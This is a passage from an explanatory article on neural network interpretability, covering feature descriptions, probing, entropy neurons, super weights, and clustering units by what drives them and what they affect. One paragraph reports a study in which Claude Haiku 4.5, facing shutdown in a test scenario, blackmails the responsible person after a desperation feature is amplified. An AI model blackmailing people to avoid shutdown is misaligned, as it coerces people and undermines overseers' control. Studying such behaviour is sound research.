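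Features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller pushes. The rank correlation between closeness and the required push was −0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2 9B and −0.288 in one layer of the 2-billion-parameter version. But the geometry hardly predicted the size of the push, and the link disappeared in a very late layer of the smaller model. Khan and colleagues also detected refusals by keyword, a method that missed more than 40 per cent of them. If their explanation is right, some of the effect that researchers attribute to a steered feature comes from its neighbours.

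### Adding the features downstream

The list of promoted tokens leaves out effects that pass through later layers. *Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example in which a model asked for the colour of grass answered "Green". Two features in similar layers, A and B, were active on this prompt. Both activated on text about green and promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing B changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing A did not change it.

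A and B differed in the later features they fed into. The researchers ranked these later features by connection strength, adjusted for how often each connected pair was active together. Feature A fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, while B fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". When the researchers then asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing A now changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Feature A was useful for this question, but the question about grass had not required a hex code.

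To see whether the example generalised, the researchers collected 10 groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one, and varied the order in which it saw them. They then calculated a normalised rank:

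normalised rank = (position of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means that the correct feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

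With activating texts alone, the model did little better than chance. Adding downstream features helped much more than adding promoted tokens, but the improvement was modest. In a group of five, adding downstream features would move the correct feature from an average position of about 2.8 to 2.5. The test also covered only ten groups, chosen because the usual descriptions failed, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary.

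The same approach may help find features behind dangerous behaviour. The researchers tested several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses to take part. Amplifying one feature made it blackmail the person. This feature was the only candidate whose downstream features suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it.

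### Information that is present but unused

A description based on activating texts can correctly identify the information a feature carries even if the model never uses that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for such unused information in BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They used the procedure from the second section, which repeatedly removes whatever a linear probe can find, and called the test amnesic probing because it makes the model "forget" a property.

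In one experiment, researchers removed several grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, one at a time, and measured how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly. The table gives all results as percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the commonest label | Words predicted after removal | After removing random directions |
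|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation, 41 types | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries quite accurately, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did serious harm, much more than removing random directions. Across all the properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm caused by removal. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because the procedure removed 738 directions and the random control did nearly as much harm.

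BERT's accuracy was so high in this experiment because it could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point, slightly more than the random control did. So BERT sometimes used the information at least a little. It may also have used it in earlier layers, which this test could not detect.

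### Neurons that set confidence

Some neurons strongly affect the output without promoting any particular token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024) studied a group called entropy neurons in the last layer of several models. These neurons have unusually large output weights, but multiplying the weights by the unembedding gives almost the same small number for every token. A list of promoted tokens would therefore make the neurons look unimportant.

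Entropy neurons work through normalisation, which also accounts for some self-repair. They write mainly to directions in the residual stream that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. This increases the stream's length, so normalisation divides it by a larger number and every score shrinks. Suppose the stream has a length of 3 and the best token scores 5 points more than the only other token. If a neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, the length becomes 5 and the lead falls to 5 × 3/5 = 3 points. The best token's probability then falls from 99.3 to 95.3 per cent.

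To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their mean activations, once letting the normalisation divisor change and once holding it at its original value. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, holding the divisor fixed did not significantly affect the change in the loss. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of that change, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found similar neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

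In GPT-2 small, the strongest of these neurons acted as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model was right but preventing much larger losses when it was confidently wrong. Its effect was clearest in repeated text, where the model becomes very sure of what comes next. Stopping the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the model's uncertainty by up to 70 per cent. Disabling attention heads that detect repetition also lowered the neuron's activation, so these heads are part of what triggers it.

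These neurons rarely change the model's first choice, so an ablation that measures only whether that choice is right would mostly miss them. Measuring the loss or the model's uncertainty reveals them.

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that adjust every token's score according to how common the token is. The model Pythia 410M tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, and one of these neurons brings its predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. A list of the tokens this neuron promotes would show a preference for rare words but not the effect on confidence.

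### Weights and neurons that every output depends on

The opposite problem arises when removing a tiny part of a model ruins everything it writes. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed just one of the output weights of an early MLP block in Llama-7B. They measured the damage partly by perplexity. A perplexity of 6 means the model predicts text about as well as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens each time.

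| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed, large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight produces an enormous activation that stays in the residual stream through the rest of the model, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. Without the weight, the model assigns higher probability to common words such as "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model put the probability of "cold" at 81.4 per cent. With the weight removed, the most probable word was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Restoring the activation but not the weight recovered only about 43 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

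This large activation carries no information about the prompt, like the unit in the second section whose activation is always 1. Removing the super weight prevents the model from answering a question about winter, but it harms everything else the model does just as much, so the damage isn't evidence that the weight stores anything about seasons.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small groups of neurons with similar effects in 21 language models. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed when noise was added to the input, then set them to zero in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Zeroing three to nine neurons was enough in the Llama-3 and Gemma models, but it took 28 in one DeepSeek model.

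In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France after removing critical neurons. The probability of "Paris" was 74 per cent with one neuron removed, 46 per cent with two, and 0.0005 per cent with three. Someone who tested only one neuron at a time could have missed this sudden collapse. The paper reports similar collapses in two models that process both images and text, although one collapsed only after far more neurons were removed than the other.

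The size of the damage suggests that ablation did more than remove information from these models. A model that guessed evenly among all its tokens would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is at most a few hundred thousand in these models. Gemma-7B's perplexity rose from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, which means that it gave the correct tokens far lower probability, on average, than even guessing would. This fits what Li and Janson call spoofing, where an ablation gives the rest of the network misleading input.

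It is still unclear how common super weights are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead and found no measurable effect. They conclude that not all models have the weakness, but their method may have missed super weights in those five, because Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be the largest.

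Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn something new effectively by training only such important weights. They trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on science questions with four possible answers. Accuracy fell from 61 to 26 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer instead raised accuracy from 61 to 64 per cent.

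## Clustering units by what drives them and by what they affect

Describing units one at a time is slow even in a small network, so researchers often cluster units that behave alike, hoping that each cluster has its own function. Clustering requires a measure of how similar two units are, which can use either upstream or downstream information. Lange and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by clustering the same layers with four upstream measures and four downstream ones. They provisionally define a module as a cluster of similar units.

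### Four measures of similarity

The first upstream measure, covariance, compares how two units' activations vary from one input to the next. With K inputs, it is

covariance similarity = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ) × (hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

Here hᵢ(xₖ) is the activation of unit i on input k, and h̄ᵢ is the unit's mean activation. The similarity is high if the two units tend to rise above their means on the same inputs. It is just as high if one tends to rise above its mean when the other falls below its mean, because the vertical bars remove the sign.

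The second upstream measure compares the changes to an input that would alter each unit:

input similarity = |average over inputs of Σₐ (∂hᵢ/∂xₐ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xₐ)|

The sum covers every number xₐ in the input, such as every pixel of an image. Input similarity can be low even when covariance is high. Suppose one unit reads a single pixel and another reads only the pixel next to it. No pixel affects both units, so their input similarity is 0, but their covariance is high because neighbouring pixels are usually bright or dark together.

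The first downstream measure applies the same idea to the output:

output similarity = |average over inputs of Σ_b (∂y_b/∂hᵢ) × (∂y_b/∂hⱼ)|

Each y_b is one of the network's outputs, such as its score for the digit 7. Two units are similar if changing either one would have relatively large effects on the same outputs.

The second downstream measure uses the loss L:

loss similarity = |average over inputs of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|

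This second derivative measures how much a small change in one unit alters the other unit's effect on the loss. The Hessian is the table of these values for all pairs of units. Suppose two units add up to a single output that should equal t, so the squared error is (hᵢ + hⱼ − t)². The second derivative is 2, because the effect of raising one unit on the error depends on the other's value. If the units fed separate outputs with separate errors, it would be 0. Lange and colleagues took the idea from Hod Lipson, who proposed that part of a system is less modular the more its effect depends on things outside it.

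Each measure also has a normalised version, which makes eight in all:

normalised similarity = S(i, j) / √(S(i, i) × S(j, j))

Here S is any of the four measures. For covariance, the result is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. Normalising removes the effect of scale. Suppose we rescale a ReLU unit as in the second section, making its activation 1,000 times larger while keeping the outputs the same. Its covariance with every other unit becomes 1,000 times larger and its output similarity 1,000 times smaller, but the normalised measures don't change.

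### The modularity score

The clustering starts from a table of similarities between every pair of units, leaving out each unit's similarity to itself. Lange and colleagues then look for the grouping with the highest modularity score, Q, which Girvan and Newman developed to find communities in social and biological networks:

Q = sum over clusters of (w − a²)

w is the share of all similarity in the layer that is between units in the same cluster. To find a, we split each pair's similarity equally between its two units and add up the share that belongs to the cluster's units. If similarity were spread across pairs at random, in proportion to each unit's total, we would expect about a² of it to fall inside the cluster. Q is high when the units in each cluster are more alike than this random spread would make them.

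The four-unit network from the second section shows how the score works. After normalising, either upstream measure gives a similarity of 1 for h1 with h2 and for h3 with h4, and 0 for every other pair. With squared error as the loss, either downstream measure gives 1 for h1 with h3 and for h2 with h4, and 0 for the rest.

If we score the upstream grouping on upstream similarity, each cluster contains half of all the similarity (w = 1/2), and its units account for half of the total (a = 1/2), so Q = 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2. If we score the same clusters on downstream similarity, they contain none of it (w = 0), so Q = 2 × (0 − 1/4) = −1/2.

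| Grouping | Q on upstream similarity | Q on downstream similarity |
|---|---|---|
| {h1, h2} and {h3, h4} | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| {h1, h3} and {h2, h4} | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four units together | 0 | 0 |
| Every unit alone | −1/4 | −1/4 |

No grouping of these units scores below −1/2, so the best grouping under one family of measures gets the lowest possible score under the other.

We can check every grouping of four units by hand, but even ten units allow 115,975 groupings, and no known method finds the best one efficiently in every case. Lange and colleagues use a two-stage approximation. The first stage starts with the whole layer in one cluster. Each unit gets a positive or negative number, based on how far the similarities exceed what we would expect by chance, and the cluster is split by sign. The split is kept only if it raises Q, and the new clusters are then split in the same way. The second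 stage repeatedly picks a random unit and reassigns it, usually to the cluster that gives the highest Q but sometimes to a slightly worse one, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The method doesn't require choosing the number of clusters beforehand.

### Four predictions that failed

In the first version of the study, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on the MNIST digits. Each network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, and ten outputs. There were 30 training settings with nine networks each. The settings varied the strength of three techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely:

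- An L2 penalty, or weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss.
- An L1 penalty adds the sum of their absolute values, which pushes many weights to almost zero.
- Dropout silences random units at each training step, with a probability here of between 5 and 70 per cent.

Lange and colleagues discarded 21 networks that got fewer than 80 per cent of the test images right, which left 249. They also analysed 500 untrained networks with random weights for comparison. They made four predictions before starting, and all four were at least partly wrong.

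| What varied | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Q would fall, because each job would be spread over many units | Q rose, more than with either penalty |
| L2 penalty | Q would hardly change | Q rose |
| L1 penalty | Q would rise, because fewer connections would link different parts of the network | The effect was surprisingly weak |
| Similarity measure | All eight would give similar results | Trends and clusters differed |

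The prediction about the L2 penalty was based on the fact that rotating a layer's activations, so that each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't favour weights that line up with individual units, and clusters of units depend on that alignment. But a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations before it changes what the network computes. This may be why the prediction failed. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), which used a different kind of penalty, also concludes that the nonlinearity is probably essential for modular connections to emerge.

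The weak effect of the L1 penalty is less puzzling, because the L1 and L2 penalties left the networks with similar proportions of near-zero weights.

### Dropout and near-copies

Q can rise because a layer divides into more clusters or because the existing clusters become more distinct. Dropout barely changed the number of clusters, so Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout made the units within each cluster more redundant.

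For example, if a layer has two pairs of units, with a similarity of 0.5 within each pair and 0.1 between units of different pairs, Q is 0.21. If the units in each pair become exact copies, with a similarity of 1, Q rises to 0.33, although there are still only two clusters and neither has changed function. Lange and colleagues suggest that near-copies may be useful during training because one can supply the information when dropout turns off the other. They say that the resulting rise in Q has little to do with the common-sense meaning of a module.

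Other experiments also suggest that dropout produces near-copies. Gutknecht and colleagues found that silencing one random unit at a time encouraged units to duplicate one another's information. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) describes a more direct test on the incoming weights of small networks with one hidden layer and ten inputs. The weights of all the hidden units pointed in only two directions when dropout was used, but not otherwise. Units whose incoming weights point in the same direction respond to the same pattern of inputs, so they will probably fall in the same upstream cluster.

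Clusters based on connections show a similar effect. In a study summarised by the Berkeley AI research centre CHAI (2021), Filan and colleagues divided networks into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. In many conditions, networks trained with dropout and pruning (removing weights) divided more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Lange and colleagues think redundant units may explain this too.

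For the published version of their study, Lange and colleagues also trained networks with 256 units in each hidden layer and others with five hidden layers of 64 units. Dropout still raised Q in the wider networks, but its effect was much smaller relative to those of the penalties. Downstream measures, at least, also gave some evidence for the original prediction about the L1 penalty, until the penalty became strong enough to interfere with learning. In the deeper networks, dropout raised upstream Q most in the early layers and downstream Q most in the later ones.

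### Agreement within each family and between them

Two measures can give similar values of Q and still group the units differently, so Lange and colleagues compared the groupings themselves. They did this for all 28 pairs of the eight measures, always within the same layer of the same network. Their agreement score is small if two groupings are unrelated and close to 1 if one grouping almost determines the other.

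Upstream measures usually agreed well with one another, as did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Normalising made little difference. The covariance and input-gradient measures differed moderately, as did the two downstream measures. The same split between upstream and downstream measures appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

A layer might have several very different groupings with almost the same Q. Two measures could then produce different clusters by accident, even if their similarity tables were much alike. A reviewer raised this possibility, and Lange and colleagues tested it by scoring each grouping on the other measure's similarities:

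transferability = [Q(grouping B on similarities A) + Q(grouping A on similarities B)] / 2

If the disagreement were an accident of this kind, each grouping should still score well on the other measure. In the four-unit network, the transferability between an upstream and a downstream grouping is −1/2. The results for the trained networks broadly confirmed the division between the two families.

Upstream measures came to agree with one another only through training, whereas much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks with random weights. Training also slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream measures, but a large gap remained.

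The early agreement among downstream measures follows partly from their definitions. Between the points where units switch on or off, a ReLU network's outputs change in proportion to its activations. With squared error as the loss, the loss similarity of two units would then be exactly twice their output similarity, whatever the weights were. The usual classification loss gives different outputs different importance, but loss similarity still depends on the same output gradients. Agreement between loss similarity and output similarity is therefore weak evidence that a trained network contains real groups of units.

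### Why training might align the two sides

We might have expected training to do more, because a unit's downstream effect determines how its incoming weights change. In one step of training on one input, the incoming weight wᵢₐ, which connects input xₐ to unit i, changes by

change in wᵢₐ = −η × (∂L/∂hᵢ) × xₐ

if the unit is active, and by nothing if its ReLU has set it to zero. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Two units with the same effect on the loss that are active on the same inputs therefore receive identical changes to their incoming weights. As these changes add up, the units should come to respond to similar inputs.

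The influence also runs the other way. The weight v_bᵢ from unit i to output b changes by

change in v_bᵢ = −η × (∂L/∂y_b) × hᵢ

so two units that always have the same activation receive identical changes to their outgoing weights.

Identical updates preserve any initial difference between two weights, but weight decay can remove it. Suppose we fix the incoming weights of the four-unit network and continue training only its outgoing weights. At first, h1 has a weight of 1 to yA, and h2 has a weight of 0. The network makes no errors, so training without weight decay would leave these weights unchanged. Weight decay of strength γ also multiplies every outgoing weight by 1 − ηγ at each step. The errors still change both weights equally, because h1 and h2 have identical activations, so the difference between the weights shrinks by this factor each time.

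Eventually, both weights to yA will be close to 0.5. The sum of the two contributions is still about x1, but the squared weights now add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The same happens with the weights to yB, and with those of h3 and h4:

| Unit | Weights to yA and yB at first | Weights after long training with weak decay |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 and 0 | about 0.5 and 0.5 |
| h2 | 0 and 1 | about 0.5 and 0.5 |
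| h3 | 1 and 0 | about 0.5 and −0.5 |
| h4 | 0 and −1 | about 0.5 and −0.5 |

The output similarity of h1 and h3 is now 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, while h1 and h2 have the same downstream effect. The downstream grouping is now {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}, the same as the upstream grouping.

This can take a long time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.001, the difference between two weights halves about every 6,900 steps. With a decay strength of 0.00001, it halves about every 690,000 steps.

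Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, give a more general argument for alignment. For each pair of units in a layer, they consider the average product of their values, hᵢ × hⱼ, and the average product of their loss gradients, gᵢ × gⱼ. The first is upstream information and the second is downstream information. When training has settled down, the average products of the values should stop changing. Three influences on them must then cancel:

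learning − 2γ × (products of values) + ηz² × (products of gradients) = 0

Here z is the average squared length of the layer's input. Randomness in individual training steps spreads the values out along the directions of the gradients, while weight decay shrinks them. Under further conditions, the learning term follows the same pattern as the noise and decay terms. The table of value products is then proportional to the table of gradient products, so units that vary together also affect the loss together.

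Ziyin and colleagues tested this by correlating the entries of the two tables. In the last layers of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation exceeded 0.7 early in training. They also found alignment in a six-layer transformer with 100 million parameters, and it was stronger than the alignment between random data or between different attention heads.

But a high correlation doesn't guarantee matching clusters. In the original four-unit network, the table of activation covariances and the table of output-gradient products, with signs kept, have a correlation of 0.38, yet they produce completely different groupings. The tables include each unit's product with itself, which Lange and colleagues leave out.

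### Why the alignment was weak

Ziyin and colleagues expect alignment to fail in early layers, and also when weight decay is small, because training would then take impractically long to reach it. In their experiments on fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved alignment, and deeper layers tended to be better aligned than earlier ones. Lange and colleagues used a decay strength of only 0.00001 in 22 of their 30 original settings, and most of their networks had just two hidden layers. Penalties may also have helped in their experiments, since the two families agreed moderately under strong L1 penalties, but only with the unnormalised downstream measures.

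The ReLU is another obstacle, since a unit learns only from inputs on which it is active. Suppose two units both promote the digit 7 but start with different random incoming weights. One might be active mostly on sevens with a crossbar and the other mostly on sevens without. Each would then learn mostly from the sevens that activate it, so the two units could become more specialised instead of more alike.

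Complete alignment would not always be desirable either. A network that adds up different pieces of evidence for the same answer needs units that respond to different inputs but have the same effect. In the four-unit network, yA can be x1 + x2 only if some units carry x1 and others carry x2.

A network can also solve a task in many ways. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* describes a task in which a network must compute four independent functions of its inputs. The network could keep the four computations separate throughout, but in many other solutions the early layers mix the inputs and the later layers undo the mixing. Units in the middle of such a network would respond to mixtures of inputs, so we would have no reason to expect their upstream clusters to match the four outputs.

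Units grouped by what drives them can also have similar effects on the output when the task and the training both favor it. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks that learned to separate two mixed chaotic signals. Training penalized information shared between two groups of units. The units' activities formed distinct groups, with an average Q of 0.375. In one example, the first group also had strong output weights for one signal and weak ones for the other, and the second group had the reverse. The MNIST task has no such division, because the ten digits share many strokes.

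### The task, the signs and chance

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST may not have a meaningful modular solution, and they think upstream and downstream clusters could match better in larger networks with more structured tasks. Most 64-unit layers divided into two to six clusters, and training hardly changed this number, so they think it depends more on the images than on what the networks learned.

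Their measures also discard some information. Ignoring signs groups h2 with h4, which makes sense if we want to know which output a unit affects, but not if we want to know whether it raises or lowers that output.

Opposite effects can also cancel before the measures take the absolute value. If one unit raises the scores for 4 and 9 by 1 each, and another raises the score for 4 by 1 and lowers the score for 9 by 1, their output similarity is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, the same as for two units that affect no digits in common. Effects can cancel across images too, because the measures average the products before taking the absolute value.

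A positive modularity score, Q, doesn't show that a layer has modules, because putting the whole layer into one cluster always gives a Q of 0 and the best grouping can never score below that. Q was also designed for networks of connections, where it makes sense to ask how many links we would expect if they formed at random. Similarities between units are less free to vary. If h1 is an exact copy of h2, and h2 of h3, then h1 must also be a copy of h3, so we should expect some clustering even without modules. Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious that Q's chance baseline applies to similarities between units, which makes their comparison with untrained networks important.

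Comparing units in pairs can also miss larger groups, just as ranking units one at a time can miss important pairs. For example, if one unit is active only when exactly one of two independent units is active, the three pairs can all have zero covariance. A module may also consist of combinations of units rather than whole units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found separable functions in combinations of units, even in networks where no grouping of single units separated those functions well.

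These problems limit how much we should infer from any particular cluster, but the main result still holds. All eight measures discard signs and use the same Q, yet measures from the same family still agreed much better than measures from different families.

### Larger networks

No one seems to have published a replication of the full comparison on a large network. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, clustering about 16,000 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of the language model Gemma-2 2B. It first grouped features that tended to be active in the same stretches of 256 tokens, using 50,000 documents, and then grouped them by the cosine similarity of the directions they add to the residual stream.

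The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above that of randomly shuffled groupings. Li and colleagues divided the features into two clusters by when they were active. One cluster was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text, and features in the same cluster tended to have similar directions.

This result can be compared only loosely with the MNIST results, which seem to conflict with it. With so many features, even slight agreement can be hundreds of standard deviations above chance, so the figure doesn't measure how closely the groupings match. A feature's direction also captures only part of the downstream information, because it leaves out the effects of later layers.

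The result doesn't extend to every model. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes a similar analysis of two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Features that were active together formed clear groups, but their directions hardly reflected these groups. The average similarity between directions differed by only 0.075 standard deviations within and between groups.

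Individual neurons in language models can also share a downstream effect even when different inputs activate them. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes six neurons whose output directions have cosine similarities of 0.52 to 0.73 with one another. One is active in the middle of clauses and inactive at their boundaries, while another is most active on lists and parallel phrases. Another neuron, outside these six, has a cosine similarity of 0.838 with the average output direction of a group that includes them, but is active in different contexts. Clustering these neurons by their output weights would probably group them together, but clustering them by activation might not.

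### Combining incoming and outgoing information

In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017), Watanabe and colleagues group units that have similar patterns of connections to both the previous layer and the next one. They count only weights above a chosen size as connections.

This works well if upstream and downstream information agree. In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), Watanabe and colleagues trained a network on data from three independent networks, each with its own inputs and outputs. The method recovered all three. But units in the same independent network share both inputs and outputs, so the test could not show what happens when upstream and downstream information conflict.

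In the four-unit network, upstream similarity and downstream similarity each reveal two clear groups, but their sum reveals none. When we add them, h1 is as similar to h2 as it is to h3, and the same is true of h4. The upstream and downstream groupings then each have a Q of 0, no better than putting all the units into one cluster.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, combine the two sides differently. Instead of comparing units' connections, they look for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that contribute to the same predictions. They score each neuron on each of ten million prompts by

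attribution = |h × ∂log p/∂h|

where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. This is activation times derivative, without the sign. The researchers keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer on each prompt, then connect pairs that appear together much more often than chance would predict. For example, if two neurons each appear on one prompt in 1,000, we would expect them to appear together on about ten of the ten million prompts. Appearing together on 100 would be strong evidence of a link.

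To find clusters, Shilov and colleagues replace Q with a score whose resolution they can adjust. Higher resolution gives smaller clusters. Because no single setting suits every computation, they pool the results from six, which produces thousands of candidate clusters. One consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel when the previous word is "an".

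Their method measures something different from either of the groupings that Lange and colleagues compared. For example, it would not connect h1 and h3 in the four-unit network, even though both affect only yA, because they contribute to yA together only as often as expected by chance. Each contributes on half of the inputs, and both contribute on a quarter.

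## Whether clusters of units do separate jobs

A clustering method will find groups of units even in a network with random weights, so a cluster isn't necessarily a module. A module has to do a job that the rest of the network doesn't. The usual test is a double dissociation between two clusters.

Researchers have to decide what a network's jobs are before they can ask whether clusters of units do them separately. In the four-unit network, h1 and h2 copy x1, h3 and h4 copy x2, h1 and h3 feed yA, and h2 and h4 feed yB. Removing the downstream cluster {h1, h3} sets yA to zero on every input and leaves yB intact, and removing {h2, h4} does the reverse. These clusters are modules if the network's jobs are to produce its two outputs. Removing the upstream cluster {h1, h2} makes both outputs wrong, but only when x1 is 1, and removing {h3, h4} makes both wrong only when x2 is 1. The upstream clusters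 are modules if the jobs are responding to x1 and responding to x2.

Ablation is an independent test of clusters built from activations or weights, because the clustering doesn't guarantee what will happen when the units are removed. It is a less independent test of clusters built from downstream effects, because it partly repeats the measurement used to build them.

In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) clustered groups of units by the effects of removing them. They trained a network from scratch five times to steer a robot that guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They divided one layer of each network into ten groups of units, removed one group at a time, and recorded how the robot's sideways and turning movements changed on 24 images. The 50 results formed six clusters. Removing the groups in some clusters shifted the robot strongly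 to the right, but this doesn't confirm that the clusters are real, because the groups were clustered by the similarity of their effects. Every cluster also included groups from at least four of the five networks, which is more informative because the method did not guarantee it. However, each removal pushed the output in one direction regardless of the image, so the groups could differ in only a few ways.

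### Comparing clusters with random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, ablated clusters of units in several image classifiers. To form the clusters, they linked units by either the absolute size of the weights between them or how closely their pre-ReLU activations were correlated. They then used spectral clustering, a method for finding groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them, to divide each ImageNet network into 32 clusters and each smaller network into 16. Because a cluster could span several layers, they ablated the part in each layer separately.

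Hod and colleagues compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. In effect, they ranked the 20 groups by how much accuracy the network lost without them and gave the cluster a score:

p = (rank − 0.5) / 20

The most damaging group has a rank of 1, so its p is 0.025. The least damaging has a p of 0.975. The researchers then averaged −ln p over all the clusters in a network, which would give about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups.

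They also measured the size of the damage:

relative damage = 2x / (x + μ)

Here x is the accuracy lost without the cluster, and μ is the average accuracy lost for the random groups. A value of 1 means equal damage, and a value of 1.2 for a single cluster means 50 per cent more damage than the random average.

Finally, they used the same formula to compare how unevenly the damage fell across classes, where x is now the gap between the most and least affected classes. The table shows the range of results across four ways of clustering.

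| Network and images | Average of −ln p (chance 0.98) | Relative damage | Relative unevenness across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.46 to 2.13 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 to 1.73 | 0.81 to 1.08 | 0.53 to 0.64 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 to 1.56 | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.41 to 0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66 to 2.54 | 1.06 to 1.21 | 0.79 to 0.88 |
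| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.29 to 1.42 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

The first two measures can give different results when a few clusters matter a great deal. In most of the networks, the average of −ln p was above chance, but the typical cluster did no more damage than a random group. Suppose that four of ten clusters do more damage than all their random groups, and the other six do less than all of theirs. The average of −ln p is then 1.49, even though most of the clusters matter less than random groups do. Hod and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to find clusters worth studying further.

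The results for classes are more negative. Removing a cluster that recognises one class should reduce performance on that class far more than on the others, but removing a typical cluster spread the damage across classes more evenly than removing random units did. This held for every network and clustering method tested.

Clusters did better on a test of shared visual features. Hod and colleagues optimised an image to excite a whole cluster as strongly as possible, and did the same for random groups of units for comparison. The advantage over random groups was largest for activation-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 network, but this is hardly an independent test, because one image should easily excite units whose activations tend to rise together. Weight-based clusters in VGG-16 and VGG-19 had a smaller advantage, which is better evidence that the units in a cluster respond to related features.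 The test still only shows what drives the units, and Hod and colleagues note that their method doesn't identify what any cluster does.

### Co-active units in language models

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) takes its clustering method from brain imaging. Independent component analysis splits a mixture of signals into parts that are as statistically independent as possible, and neuroscientists use it to find brain regions that are active together. Liu and colleagues applied it to the outputs of the MLP blocks in three language models. In GPT-2, the units were the 9,216 numbers that the blocks add to the residual stream, rather than the neurons inside the blocks.

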